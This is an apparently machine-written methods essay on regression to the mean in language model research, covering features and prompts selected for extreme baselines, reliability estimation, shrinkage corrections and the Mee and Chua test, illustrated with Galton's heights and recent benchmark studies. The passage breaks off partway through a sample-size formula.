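# Regression to the mean in features and prompts selected for extreme baselines, and how paired contrasts and held-out selection deal with it

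## Why extreme measurements fall back when repeated

Regression to the mean is the tendency of things picked for an extreme measurement to give a less extreme one the next time. Doctors see it in patients with high blood pressure, and teachers see it in the students who did worst on a test. Language model researchers see it too, because they often pick the parts of a model that respond most strongly, or the inputs on which it behaves worst, and then try to change what they picked.

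Suppose a model has 10,000 internal features, which are components whose activity a researcher can measure. The researcher runs a random sample of texts through the model, records the average activity of each feature and keeps the 100 most active. The average is 10, in arbitrary units, across all 10,000 features and 15.3 across the chosen 100. The researcher then measures the same 100 features on a second random sample. Their average is now 14.0, although the model has not changed.

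The figures are invented. They follow from assuming that the readings form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, and that luck in the choice of texts accounts for a quarter of the variance (the standard deviation squared, here 4). If the researcher had changed the model between the two samples, the change would have seemed to cause the drop of 1.3.

### Features, prompts and what counts as luck

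As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A feature is a direction in the space of those numbers, or a learned component, whose value a researcher can read and change. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) treats this value as a coordinate that measures how far the activations extend along the direction. Researchers often find features by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds the activations from a few entries in a large dictionary.

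"Most active" can mean having the largest average activation, as in the example, or being selected by the autoencoder on the largest share of tokens (words and word fragments), which is the measure in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) lists ranking features by magnitude as one use of an autoencoder's output. Others rank features by how much removing them changes the model. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that this method often picks features that depend on the random seed of the training run, though it attributes this to one dominant direction in the activations, not to lucky readings.

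A prompt is a text that the model responds to, and its measurement is a score for the response, such as how often the model answers correctly. The statistics are the same for features and prompts, so "unit" will mean whichever one a researcher selects and measures. An intervention deliberately changes the model's workings, such as by adding a direction to the activations (steering) or removing one (ablation).

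Each unit has a true level, the average it would show over unlimited measurements under unchanged conditions. Noise is the difference between a single measurement and that level. For a feature, noise can come from which texts happened to be in the sample. For a prompt, it can come from the model itself. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026), on replacing one commercial model with another, notes that repeated queries to the same model return varying answers. The selection baseline, B, is the measurement that a researcher uses to decide which units to keep. A fresh measurement has noise independent of the noise in B, like the reading from the second sample of texts.

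So B is the true level plus noise. Reliability, written ρ, is the share of the variance between units in the baseline that comes from their true levels. In the example, the true levels have a variance of 3 and the noise has a variance of 1, so ρ = 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. *The Same Problem by Different Names* (Fontanari and Santos, 2026) sets up the same model for biological and clinical measurements and defines reliability by the same ratio.

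### Selecting high readings selects luck

A feature can read high because its true level is high, because the sampled texts happened to suit it, or both. The researcher sees only the sum of true level and luck. A feature that reads 15 might have a true level of 14 and luck of +1, or a true level of 16 and luck of −1. The two kinds of luck are equally common, but true levels of 14 are about 28 times as common as true levels of 16 in this population, because 16 lies much further out on the bell curve. Most features that read 15 therefore have true levels below 15.

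The same applies to the whole group of 100. Their average measurement is 5.3 above the population's, with 4.0 of that coming from their true levels and 1.3 from luck. On the second sample their true levels are unchanged, but the luck is drawn again and averages zero.

Extreme measurements fall back even when the values don't follow a bell curve, and those of real features often don't. In the baseline autoencoder in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, most features were rarely used and a minority were heavily used. For a feature with any given true level, the readings that clear a high cutoff are those with the higher noise values, so the average noise above the cutoff cannot be negative. If noise has any effect on which features are selected, that average is positive and the selected group will on average fall back when measured again.

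How far a selected group falls back depends on how reliable the measurement is. When every unit has the same true level, all measured differences are luck, and the group falls to the population average. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* illustrates this with two independent draws from a bell curve centred on zero. If the first draw is 1, the expected value of the second is still 0. Measurements without noise repeat exactly, so the group doesn't fall back at all. Most measurements lie between these two cases.

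### Galton's heights

The name goes back to Francis Galton, whose 1886 paper *Regression Towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* compared the heights of 928 adult children with those of their parents, 205 couples in all. Galton multiplied women's heights by 1.08 and averaged each couple's heights into a single "mid-parent" height. The population average was about 68¼ inches. Couples with a mid-parent height of 70.5 inches had children with a median height of 69.5, and those at 65.5 inches had children with a median of 66.7. Overall, the children's heights were about two thirds as far from the average as their parents' mid-parent heights.

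Galton wanted to know why each generation's heights weren't more varied than the last, as he would expect if children's heights scattered around their parents'. Krashniak and Lamm, in *Was regression to the mean really the solution to Darwin's problem*, describe how he modelled the puzzle with lead balls falling through rows of pins, and supposed that "inclined chutes" squeezed the balls together before each new scattering. The 1886 paper suggests a biological equivalent of the chutes. A child inherits partly from remote ancestors, whose average is that of the population, and this inheritance dilutes the parents' deviation from that average.

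The pattern also appears in reverse, from children to parents. When Galton read his table by the children's heights, he found that a tall man's mid-parent deviated from the average only a third as much as the man himself. Ancestry may dilute what a parent passes to a child, but it can't explain this result, because children pass nothing to their parents by inheritance. Brothers show the pattern as well, though neither is the other's ancestor. A process that runs in only one direction can't produce a symmetrical pattern, but an imperfect correlation between two measurements is enough to produce it.

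The two fractions differ, two thirds one way and one third the other, because averaging two people into one mid-parent makes mid-parents less varied than children, not because regression has a direction. *Imprecision Can Promote Illusions of Understanding* uses standard deviations of 2 inches for parents and 2.8 for children, with a correlation of 0.5. A child's expected deviation is then 0.7 of the parents', and the parents' expected deviation is 0.36 of the child's. When deviations are measured in standard deviations, the fraction is one half both ways.

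Historians disagree about whether Galton drew this conclusion himself. Fontanari and Santos give the usual account, in which he saw the reversal and had to drop the causal reading. Krashniak and Lamm (2021), in *Francis Galton’s regression towards mediocrity and the stability of types*, argue that he never gave up his inheritance process, and that later biometricians developed the statistical explanation and credited it to him. The 1886 paper supports Krashniak and Lamm at least in part, because it gives the ancestral explanation, with its image of wine and water, within a page of the reversed fraction.

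Features show the same pattern. The 100 features with the highest readings on the second sample average 15.3 on that sample but 14.0 on the first. Nothing done to the model after the first sample could have lowered that sample's readings.

### A program that gets better and worse by itself

The classic example for AI research comes from the passage on *Regression Effects* in the textbook *Empirical Methods for Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, 1995). Cohen imagines a Dr. X who runs a program on 100 test problems and then modifies it. To avoid another hundred runs, Dr. X tests the new version only on the ten problems where the old one scored lowest, and is delighted to see the scores go up.

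Cohen replies by asking whether chance plays any role in the scores. If it does, Dr. X could have rerun the old program, unmodified, on those ten problems and expected higher scores. On the ten highest-scoring problems, the same program would seem to have become worse. The effect is clearest in Cohen's hypothetical case where all 100 problems are equally hard, so the ranking is pure luck. The design is also flawed because a problem with the lowest possible score cannot score any lower, so any change would be an increase. If Dr. X had ranked the problems and taken every tenth one, the sample would have included about as much good luck as bad.

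Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, put 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times each to two versions of a small language model, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Of the 454 questions on which Llama 3 did badly, 163 showed a reliable improvement with Llama 3.1 and none showed a reliable decline. Of the 187 on which Llama 3 did well, 105 declined and none improved. Cacioli attributes this asymmetry to regression to the mean, as well as real differences between the versions, such as a loss in physics and gains in three other subjects.

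Luck in the answers can explain only part of this pattern, because reliability was about 0.97 for both versions and the test for reliable change already filtered out differences that noise could easily produce. The study's design also contributed, because scores near zero have little room to fall and Cacioli had excluded questions that stayed at zero in both versions. Every remaining question that started at zero had therefore gone up.

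### The regression fallacy

Dr. X commits the regression fallacy, which is crediting an intervention with a change that selection alone predicts. T is the treated measurement, taken with the intervention in place. For the 100 features, the before-and-after gap, T − B, has an expected value of −1.3 even if the intervention does nothing.

Regression to the mean can exaggerate or understate an intervention's effect, depending on which way the researcher hoped the measurement would move. If an ablation is meant to reduce the activation of the most active features, its apparent effect includes a drop of 1.3 units that it did not cause. Steering meant to increase their activation has to add 1.3 units just to offset that drop. Similarly, a fix that does nothing will tend to look effective when it is tested on the prompts where a model behaved worst.

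Senn (2011), in *Francis Galton and regression to the mean*, simulated the blood pressure of 1,000 untreated people on two occasions. The population mean stayed close to 90, but the 285 people who first measured above the usual threshold of 95 averaged more than 2 points lower the second time. A clinic that calls back only those 285 misses the people who started below the threshold and rose.

Linden (2013), in *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives*, found far larger changes in the records of chronically ill patients over two years without any programme for their conditions. Average costs in the costliest fifth fell from between $20,000 and $27,000 to between $7,000 and $10,000, while those in the least costly fifth rose from under $300 to between $4,700 and $8,000. Some of this surely reflects the course of the illness rather than measurement error, but a programme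 started between the two years would still have been credited with the fall in costs.

The opposite mistake is to notice that regression is possible and conclude that the intervention did nothing. *CausalT5k* (2026), a test of causal reasoning for language models, includes a character who correctly names regression to the mean as a threat to a claim about a training programme, then asks if that settles whether the programme worked. All six models evaluated answered yes, but settling it takes a control group. The natural control for a feature or prompt is the same feature or prompt measured without the intervention, as in a paired contrast.

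### No force, and no shrinking spread

Regression to the mean doesn't require anything to pull extreme units inwards, though Galton's comparison to a spring that pulls harder the further a weight stretches it can suggest otherwise. In an example from Leroy and Frongillo (2026), *Time to Stop Focusing on Catch-Up Growth*, two people measure the same 200 children within minutes of each other. The 20 children who are shortest by the first person's measurements should have a slightly higher average height by the second person's, even though no child has grown. Some individual units can also move further from the mean. Of the 100 features in the running example, roughly one in six would measure higher the second time.

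The population as a whole stays just as spread out, even though the features that were extreme on the first sample move towards the mean. On the second sample the 10,000 features again average 10 with a standard deviation of 2. The new top 100 also averages 15.3, but only about a third of its members were in the first top 100. The rest are features whose luck was better this time. In 1933 the economist Horace Secrist mistook the temporary ups and downs of firms for a general drift of business towards mediocrity, and Fontanari and Santos recount how the statistician Harold Hotelling refuted his argument.

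## What makes a second measurement of a model differ from the first

In the running example, a quarter of the variance was due to luck. With a language model, luck can come from different prompts in the second measurement, different replies to the same prompt, and, if a second model grades the replies, different grades for the same reply. The wording of the instructions also affects the measurement, but it usually stays the same between runs, so a rerun doesn't reveal its effect.

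### More prompts or more samples

Suppose a researcher measures every unit on n prompts and takes k samples from each, where a sample is one pass through the model with its own random choice of words. If the luck in each prompt and each sample is independent, the variance between units in the baseline is

Var(B) = τ² + σ_p²/n + σ_s²/(nk)

Here τ² is the variance of the units' true levels. The prompt variance, σ_p², measures how much one unit's expected reading changes from prompt to prompt. The sampling variance, σ_s², measures how much its reading changes between samples of the same prompt. The last two terms are noise, and reliability is τ² divided by the whole sum.

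Adding prompts reduces both noise terms, while adding samples per prompt reduces only the noise from sampling responses. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025) derive the same two terms in *Beyond the Singular* for a model's score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. For a fixed total number of responses, one sample from each of many prompts therefore gives less noise than many samples from each of a few.

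In the running example the noise variance was 1. Suppose the first sample held 100 texts. The model only reads these texts and writes nothing, so σ_s² is zero and σ_p² must be 100. With 400 texts the noise variance would fall to 0.25 and reliability would rise from 0.75 to 0.92. Running the original 100 texts four times would leave it at 0.75. (A text that excites every feature equally doesn't count towards σ_p², because it leaves the ranking of features unchanged.)

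The terms change meaning when the units are prompts. A researcher looking for the prompts that a model handles worst wants to find differences between prompts, so those differences belong in τ². Because each unit is a single prompt, the middle term disappears and the noise is σ_s²/k, which only more samples can reduce.

### The same texts and new texts

A model's activations on a fixed text are almost identical on every run, because computing them involves no randomness. If the researcher reruns the first 100 texts, the 100 most active features will average 15.3 again, and their average will fall to 14.0 only on new texts. Someone who checked the measurement by repeating it on the same texts might therefore take its reliability to be 1, but its reliability for ranking features in general is 0.75.

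Results from a rerun on the same texts apply only to those texts. For test scores, *New Report*, a 2026 summary of guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", how well a model does on the questions in the benchmark, from "generalized accuracy", how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. On one set of hard science questions, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) also treats benchmark questions as a sample from a larger, unseen population.

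If the researcher intervenes and then measures the features again on the original texts, the same luck is present in both measurements, so the difference between them includes no regression to the mean. The baseline of 15.3 still overstates how active the features are on other texts.

The arithmetic implies that the average falls on new texts. The nearest published evidence shows how much the effects of connections between a model's components vary, but it doesn't measure the fall itself. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much each connection in GPT-2 small, an early language model, contributed to an answer by replacing the signal it carried with the signal from an altered input. The calculation is exact for one input and one alteration, but across inputs the standard deviation of a connection's effect was often about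 half its mean.

This affects which connections a researcher selects. Méloux and colleagues resampled their data 100 times and used a faster approximate method to select the important connections each time. On average, two selections shared 56% of the connections that appeared in either. When they generated new datasets instead, the overlap was 79%, so resampling may overstate how much a selection would change on fresh data.

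### Random answers to the same prompt

Sampled behaviour regresses even when the prompt stays the same. If a model has an even chance of answering a prompt correctly, it will give two or fewer correct answers out of ten about 5% of the time. A researcher who keeps every prompt that scores two or less will therefore keep some prompts of this kind. When the model answers each of those prompts ten more times, they will average five correct answers.

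Zhang and colleagues collected 50 answers per question from four open models. They set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, to 0.7. On 1,319 school mathematics problems, the best and worst single runs were 2.3 points apart for Qwen 2.5 7B and 18.6 points apart for Llama 3.1 8B. Independent random variation on each question would typically separate the best and worst of 50 runs by no more than about four points, so something else must have differed between the Llama runs.

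Researchers often avoid this variation with greedy decoding, which sets the temperature to zero and always takes the most likely next token. Repeated runs then usually give the same score, but that score may reflect an unusual answer. Llama 3.1 8B scored 24.8% on a set of reasoning problems under greedy decoding, against an average of 29.0% over the 50 samples. A temperature of zero also doesn't guarantee identical reruns. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites a finding that differences in computing infrastructure alone produced standard deviations in accuracy of up to nine percentage points.

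Open-ended tasks have no answer key, which makes them noisier. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10% to 34% of the variance in output to sampling from the same model. Grading adds more noise. When a language model repeatedly graded answers in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), 44.7% of the variance in scores was noise within a question, so a single score has a reliability of about 0.55. Averaging four scores would raise it to about 0.83, if the errors are independent.

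### How much of Cacioli's pattern is noise

Cacioli's comparison of model versions, in which low-scoring questions rose and high-scoring ones fell, can help separate noise from other causes. The study covered Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question, at a temperature of 0.7. To estimate reliability, Cacioli repeatedly split the ten answers a model gave to each question into two random halves and correlated the halves, adjusting for their shorter length. The four models had reliabilities between 0.966 and 0.996.

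Cacioli then applied the Reliable Change Index, which psychologists use to decide if a patient has changed by more than measurement error would explain:

RCI = (new score − old score) / S_diff

S_diff = √(SEM₁² + SEM₂²), where SEM = SD × √(1 − ρ)

SEM, the standard error of measurement, is the typical size of the noise in one score, and SD is the standard deviation of the scores. S_diff is larger than either SEM because both scores contain noise. An early version of the index left out the √2 that accounts for this, and Christensen and Mendoza added it in 1986, according to *Modelling the CTT RCI (Reliable Change Index)* (2025). An index above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as reliable change because noise alone should produce a value that extreme only one time in twenty. That rate applies to a question chosen without regard to its first score. If a researcher chose the question because it scored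 badly, noise alone makes a rise more likely than a fall, and the index doesn't correct for that.

For the Llama pair, S_diff was 0.085, so a question's accuracy had to change by at least 0.167 to be detectable. Accuracy moved in steps of a tenth, so the smallest detectable change was two answers out of ten. A question with one correct answer or none cannot lose two, and a question with nine or ten cannot gain two. This largely explains why no low-scoring question got worse and no high-scoring one improved, since hardly any of them had room to change that much.

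The 163 rises among low-scoring questions and the 105 falls among high-scoring ones are better evidence. Llama 3 averaged 37% with a reliability of 0.973, so by the usual formula for regression, it would average only 1% in a repeat on questions it had never answered correctly (0.37 × (1 − 0.973)). Some questions would still clear the threshold by luck. We can roughly estimate how many by assuming that the true accuracies follow a beta distribution, which can pile up at zero and one as these scores do. With this distribution and its actual mean and reliability, Llama 3 would always miss 48% of questions and always get 23% right, close to the actual 45% and 26%. If it had answered everything again with unchanged accuracy, about 35 low-scoring questions would have risen by two answers or more, and 35 to 45 high-scoring ones would have fallen by as much. On this estimate, luck accounts for about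 a fifth of the rises and a third or more of the falls.

The Qwen results suggest the same. The Qwen models' answers were more reliable (0.988 and 0.996), so chance should have changed the scores on fewer questions. Yet scores changed reliably on 28.0% of all 2,000 questions between the Qwen versions, compared with 21.3% for Llama. Of the 273 low-scoring questions that Cacioli analysed for Qwen, 82.8% changed, all upwards. Of the 218 high-scoring questions, 81.2% changed, mostly downwards.

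Most of the rest must come from real differences between versions. Two versions of a model, like Galton's brothers, are similar but not identical, so their scores would regress even without noise. The old version's worst questions include many where it had a weakness that the new version doesn't share. The new version will do better on those questions even if it is no better overall, and it will do worse on some of the old version's best questions. Taking more samples would not remove this kind of regression.

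Cacioli argues that regression can't explain all of the change, because Llama 3.1 got worse at physics while Qwen 3 got worse at law, and regression doesn't depend on subject. That is good evidence of real change, but the paper's check against chance is weaker than it looks. The paper reports 321 improvements and 270 deteriorations among the 952 Llama questions analysed, but elsewhere it reports 11.0% and 10.3% of the full 2,000, which is 220 and 206. The larger counts cannot be right, since they would leave 323 changes among the 311 questions of middling difficulty. The paper compares these larger counts with a limit of 229, obtained by shuffling the version labels, but the smaller counts do not exceed that limit.

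The index also flags change too easily on questions of middling difficulty. It uses a single S_diff averaged over the whole benchmark, including the many questions whose results never varied. If both versions answer a question correctly half the time, their scores on it would differ by two or more answers in about half of all comparisons, and the index would count each of those differences as reliable change. Cacioli acknowledges the simplification, though he reports that using separate thresholds by difficulty flagged even more change.

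Cacioli also compared the Llama pair using one greedy run per version, which takes less compute. This method flagged 329 questions as changed, but 83 of those (25%) showed no reliable change on the index. It missed 179 (42%) of the 425 questions that the index classed as changed. The paper's abstract describes the 25% as a share of unchanged questions, but it is a share of flagged ones. Because the index itself misclassifies some questions, both percentages measure disagreement between the two methods rather than error against a known truth.

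### Wording and judges

Asking a thousand questions in one template averages out the noise from the choice of questions, but not the effect of the template. More generally, extra prompts reduce noise only if they differ in whatever causes it. Messing extends the variance formula to wordings and judges, dividing each part of the variance by the number of wordings or judges averaged over. Error bars based only on reruns omit the variance from wordings and judges, so he advises treating such error bars as lower bounds.

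How much wording matters depends on the task. On a multiple-choice test, Messing found that four wordings gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, and wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the estimated score. He excluded a fifth wording that didn't ask for a letter, which led many answers to run on and get cut off. Scoring those answers as wrong would have raised wording's share of the variance to 70%.

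On a safety benchmark, wording contributed less than 0.5%, the choice of judge model contributed 43.8%, and disagreement between judges about particular items contributed 16.7%. A judge that is harsh on everything lowers all the scores without changing the ranking, though switching to that judge after the intervention would look like an effect. Disagreement about particular items affects selection because it changes which items look worst.

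*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) found a similar order in a multilingual study. The judge's identity explained 8.7% of the variance in scores and the prompting strategy explained 1.2%, but the combination of the two explained another 5.6%. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), replacing a structured scoring form with a one-sentence instruction cut one judge's agreement with the reference scores by 4.8 to 6.5 points. The size of the effect changed with a different judge and model, and its direction also changed on hard queries.

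Wording can matter far more in other settings. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, tried about 40 instructions per task on six embedding models, which turn texts into vectors for search and comparison. The standard deviation across instructions was typically 2% to 6% of the mean score, but it reached 30% to 45% for some combinations of model and task. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, had 13 models take personality tests in the role of five people. For many questions, changes that should make no difference, such as rewording the task or labelling the options with letters instead of numbers, together explained more of the variation in answers than which person the model was playing. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, and the descriptions of the five people may have contained little about the traits in the tests.

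The wording of prompts can change a feature itself as well as its reading. Researchers often build a feature's direction by subtracting the average activations on one set of prompts from the average on another. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, did this with prompts that announce a test and prompts that read like ordinary use, putting the same task texts into 36 pairs of wordings. When he built directions from separate halves of the texts using the same pair of wordings, they had a cosine similarity of 0.9995 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). Directions from different pairs had a similarity of only 0.37.

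Other researchers had used such directions to study whether larger models are better at recognising tests. Across four sizes of Qwen 2.5, Noël found that the correlation between score and model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 depending on the wording. Differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the score. With one wording, his measure of reliability for comparing models was 0.018. Unlimited texts would have raised it only to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would have raised it to 0.54. These figures are based on only four models. In two other model families, the reliability differed widely but was always low.

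If a researcher selects features with one template and checks them on new texts in the same template, any luck that came from the template repeats. The researcher could expect the features to fall at least as far again once the template changes too.

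## How far a selected group falls back, and how to subtract the fall

A researcher who knows how reliable a baseline is can calculate the expected fall before remeasuring anything. Let μ be the population average and F a fresh measurement of a unit whose selection baseline was B. The noise in F averages zero whatever B was, so the best prediction of F is the best prediction of the unit's true level.

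If true levels and noise both follow bell curves, this prediction is a straight line in B. Its slope is the covariance between true level and baseline, divided by the variance of the baseline. The noise in B is unrelated to the true level, so the covariance is just the variance of the true levels, and the slope is ρ:

E[F | B] = μ + ρ(B − μ)

The left-hand side is the average fresh measurement among units whose baseline was B. Subtracting B from both sides gives the expected change:

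E[F − B | B] = −(1 − ρ)(B − μ)

When a unit is measured again, its expected distance from the average is ρ times its original distance. In the earlier example, ρ was 0.75 and the average was 10, so a feature that read 15 should read 13.75 on new texts.

For a group selected above a cutoff c, the remaining step is to find how far the group's average baseline lies above μ. For a bell curve, that distance is SD(B) × φ(z)/(1 − Φ(z)), where SD(B) is the standard deviation of the baselines and z = (c − μ)/SD(B) is the cutoff in standard deviations above the mean. φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z. Φ(z) is the share of the population below the cutoff, so 1 − Φ(z) is the share selected. Multiplying the distance by the share lost gives

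expected fall = (1 − ρ) × SD(B) × φ(z)/(1 − Φ(z))

For the top 1%, z is 2.33, the height of the normal curve at z is 0.0267, and the ratio of that height to the selected fraction is 2.67. With the earlier figures, the fall is 0.25 × 2 × 2.67 = 1.33, the drop from 15.3 to 14.0. Units selected for equally low readings rise by the same amount. In 2013, Linden tested the formula on simulated medical costs for 10,000 people. For the costliest fifth, the predicted fall was within a dollar of the simulated one.

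### A noisier set of features

Now suppose the measurements are less reliable. There are again 10,000 features, but their average is 1.0, their true levels have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.4. The variances are 0.09 and 0.16, so SD(B) is 0.5 and ρ is 0.09/0.25 = 0.36. The top 1% average 2.33 at selection and 1.48 on fresh texts, a fall of 0.85 without any intervention.

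The expected fall depends on the cutoff and the noise. The middle row of the table shows this example, and the other rows differ only in the noise.

| Noise SD | Reliability | Fall of top 10% | Fall of top 1% | Fall of top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.08 |
| 0.8 | 0.12 | 1.31 | 2.00 | 2.52 |

A stricter cutoff makes the fall larger, but the selected features always lose the same share of their lead over the average (64% in the middle row). More noise increases that share. Getting from the middle row to the top one would take four times as many texts. Noise in the fresh measurement doesn't change the expected fall, but it makes any one result less certain.

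The bell curve is only an illustration. Activations are often zero and tend to have long-tailed distributions, which can considerably change how far a selected group falls back.

### Prompts that fail eight times out of ten

A beta distribution suits failure rates better than a bell curve because it is limited to values between 0 and 1, as they are. Suppose the true failure rates of a large set of prompts follow Beta(1,4), which has an average of 20%. Half the prompts fail less than 16% of the time, and only one in 625 fails more than 80% of the time.

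A researcher samples ten responses to each prompt and keeps the prompts with at least eight failures. About one prompt in 67 qualifies, and most of those have a true failure rate below 80%. The selected prompts fail 84% of the time on average in the samples used to select them, and about 63% of the time in ten fresh samples. If the researcher tested a fix on the fresh samples and compared the two rates, a fix that does nothing would appear to remove a quarter of the failures.

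The straight-line formula gives the same answer. Reliability with ten samples is 10/(10 + 1 + 4), or two thirds. The selected prompts were 64 points above the average, and two thirds of that gap remains, which puts them at 63%. The formula is exact for a beta distribution, even though the failure rates are heavily skewed. With 40 samples per prompt and the same 80% cutoff, the selected prompts would again average 84% but fall only to 77%.

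### Estimating reliability from two halves

Nobody knows the true levels, so the researcher has to estimate ρ from repeated measurements. One way is to split the texts at random into two halves, average each feature's activation on each half, and correlate the two sets of averages across features. For prompts, the researcher splits each prompt's sampled responses instead.

This correlation, r, is the reliability of half the data. Each half has twice the noise variance of the whole, so r is too low as an estimate of ρ. The Spearman-Brown formula corrects it:

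ρ = 2r/(1 + r)

In the feature example, each half has a noise variance of 0.32, so r is 0.09/0.41 = 0.22 and the formula returns 0.36. Without the correction, the predicted fall would be 1.04 instead of 0.85. The estimate from a single split can be too high or too low by chance. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) describes the usual remedy of averaging the corrected value over many splits.

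Two measurements of the same component can differ greatly in reliability. Basavaraj and Kumar (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, studied attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. They measured how closely each head's output aligned with a vector that the head computes for the current token, and how much the model's prediction error changed when they removed the aligned part. With 64 documents in each half, the split-half correlation for alignment was above 0.99 in all three models tested. For the change in error, it was 0.80 in GPT-2, 0.53 in Pythia-410M and 0.42 in Pythia-160M.

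Basavaraj and Kumar did not apply the Spearman-Brown correction, which would raise the lowest figure to about 0.59. The correction is only approximate here because they correlated ranks. A researcher who picked the Pythia-160M heads with the largest effects should then expect those effects to fall about 40% of the way back to the average on new documents. Heads picked for their alignment would show almost no such fall.

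Prompts show a similar contrast. Cacioli's reliabilities of 0.97 and above were for accuracy on each question. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) instead measured how much irrelevant context changed accuracy on each question, using 20 trials with the context and 20 without. The average split-half correlation was 0.73 on MMLU-Pro, the benchmark Cacioli used, and 0.50 on the harder HLE. The corrected values are 0.84 and 0.67. Questions selected for a large change will therefore regress more than questions selected for low accuracy.

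A split-half estimate of the true level includes any luck that both halves share. If both halves use the same prompt template and the fresh measurement uses a different one, the predicted fall will be too small.

### Shrinking the baselines or subtracting the fall

Once ρ is known, the researcher can move each baseline towards the average by replacing it with μ + ρ(B − μ), which is called shrinkage. Another option is to leave the baselines alone and subtract the expected fall from the group's average change. *Statistical methods for analyzing change over time of continuous outcomes* (Bouka, Pagkalidou and colleagues, 2026) reviews 32 methodological papers on regression to the mean in health research, eight of which contain formulas of these kinds.

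Suppose the researcher ablates part of the model and the 100 selected features then average 1.30. The change from baseline is 1.30 − 2.33 = −1.03. Regression accounts for −0.85 of this, so the estimated effect of the ablation is −0.18. Shrinking the baselines gives the same result, because their average becomes 1.48 and 1.30 − 1.48 = −0.18. It also gives a prediction for each feature, but a rough one, because the true levels of features measured at 2.33 scatter around 1.48 with a standard deviation of 0.24.

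The corrected effect is a small difference between two large numbers, so it is sensitive to the value used for ρ. It would have been −0.10 with ρ = 0.30 and −0.26 with ρ = 0.42. With 10,000 features this need not be a serious problem, because the random error in a split-half estimate of ρ would be only about 0.013. With 100 features the error would be about 0.13, enough to move the estimated effect by 0.17.

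*When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction* (Fontanari and Santos, 2025) shows how estimating ρ from the correlation between the baselines and the treated measurements can go wrong. If an intervention affects some units more than others, the correlation drops even though the measurements are no noisier. The researcher would then mistake variation in the effect for noise and subtract too much. Researchers cannot separate effect variation from noise with only two time points, so they need repeated baselines, which are much easier to get for a language model than for a wild bird.

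Fontanari and Santos mainly study a different question, whether an intervention has a larger effect on units that start high. Researchers often test this by plotting each unit's change against its baseline. If the effect doesn't depend on the starting level, the expected slope is still ρ − 1, or −0.64 in the feature example. The most active features would seem to respond most to the ablation even if it affected every feature equally.

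One popular correction for this slope is biased. Another is unbiased in theory, but its estimates vary too much in small and medium samples to be of much use. Fontanari and Santos therefore recommend leaving the slope uncorrected and testing whether it differs from ρ − 1 instead of from zero.

### The Mee and Chua test

Sometimes the researcher has only the selected units and no separate estimate of ρ. Ostermann, Willich and Lüdtke (2008), in *Regression toward the mean*, describe a test for this case that Mee and Chua published in 1991. It assumes that the treated measurement follows

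T = μ + Δ + ρ(B − μ) + error

where Δ is an effect that adds the same amount to every unit. The researcher subtracts μ from each baseline and fits a straight line to the treated measurements against these differences. The height of the line at zero is the predicted treated measurement for a unit with an average baseline. Such a unit has no regression to expect, so any gap between that height and μ is the estimated effect. An ordinary t-test then compares the gap with its standard error.

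Ostermann and colleagues illustrate the test with eight students who failed an exam, took a refresher course and sat an equivalent exam. Their average rose from 57.4 to 60.4. A paired t-test, which ignores regression, gives a one-sided p-value of 0.043. Mee and Chua assumed that the average across all students would be 75 and got a p-value of 0.16, so they concluded that regression might explain the gain.

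The students' scores don't really support that explanation, because regression to the mean requires a slope below 1 and the fitted line has a slope of 1.11. With an average of 75, the estimated effect of the course is about 5 points, more than the raw gain of 3. The p-value rose because 75 is well above every student's first score, and the line's height becomes less certain the further it extends beyond the data.

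Selected features have the same problem, because all of the top 100 have baselines above 2.16, but the test depends on the height of the line at 1.0. If the bell-curve assumptions hold, the standard error of the estimated effect is about 0.40, far too large to detect an effect of 0.18. If the researcher already knew ρ, the standard error would be about 0.05. Mee and Chua noted that the test has little power when all the baselines lie at one extreme.

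The test also needs a value for μ, the population average. Ostermann and colleagues suggest trying every plausible value. For the students, the smallest p-value was 0.0504, at a μ of about 59, so the gain was never significant at the 5% level. For 214 migraine patients who received homeopathic treatment, a quality-of-life score rose from 44.3 to 49.4 over two years. The rise was significant for any μ below 55, and the German average was about 50. Ostermann and colleagues reasonably conclude that regression alone doesn't explain the rise. But the test can't separate the treatment's effect from anything else that raises everyone's score, such as other treatments or migraines that ease with time.

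The average of all 10,000 measured features may be the wrong one to use. For example, if a feature that measured 2.33 comes from a layer where features average 1.5, and reliability within that layer is also 0.36, the feature should fall to 1.80, not 1.48. In general, an error in μ changes the predicted fall by (1 − ρ) times that error. The right average is harder to determine for prompts collected because they caused trouble for an earlier model, since the researcher may not know what population they came from.

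### How many units a study needs

Regression also affects how large a study has to be. Linden (2026), in *Regression to the Mean-Adjusted Sample-Size Determination*, derives the number of participants for a study that selects people above or below a cutoff, treats them all and has no control group. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% level, the number is

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / (M − R)²

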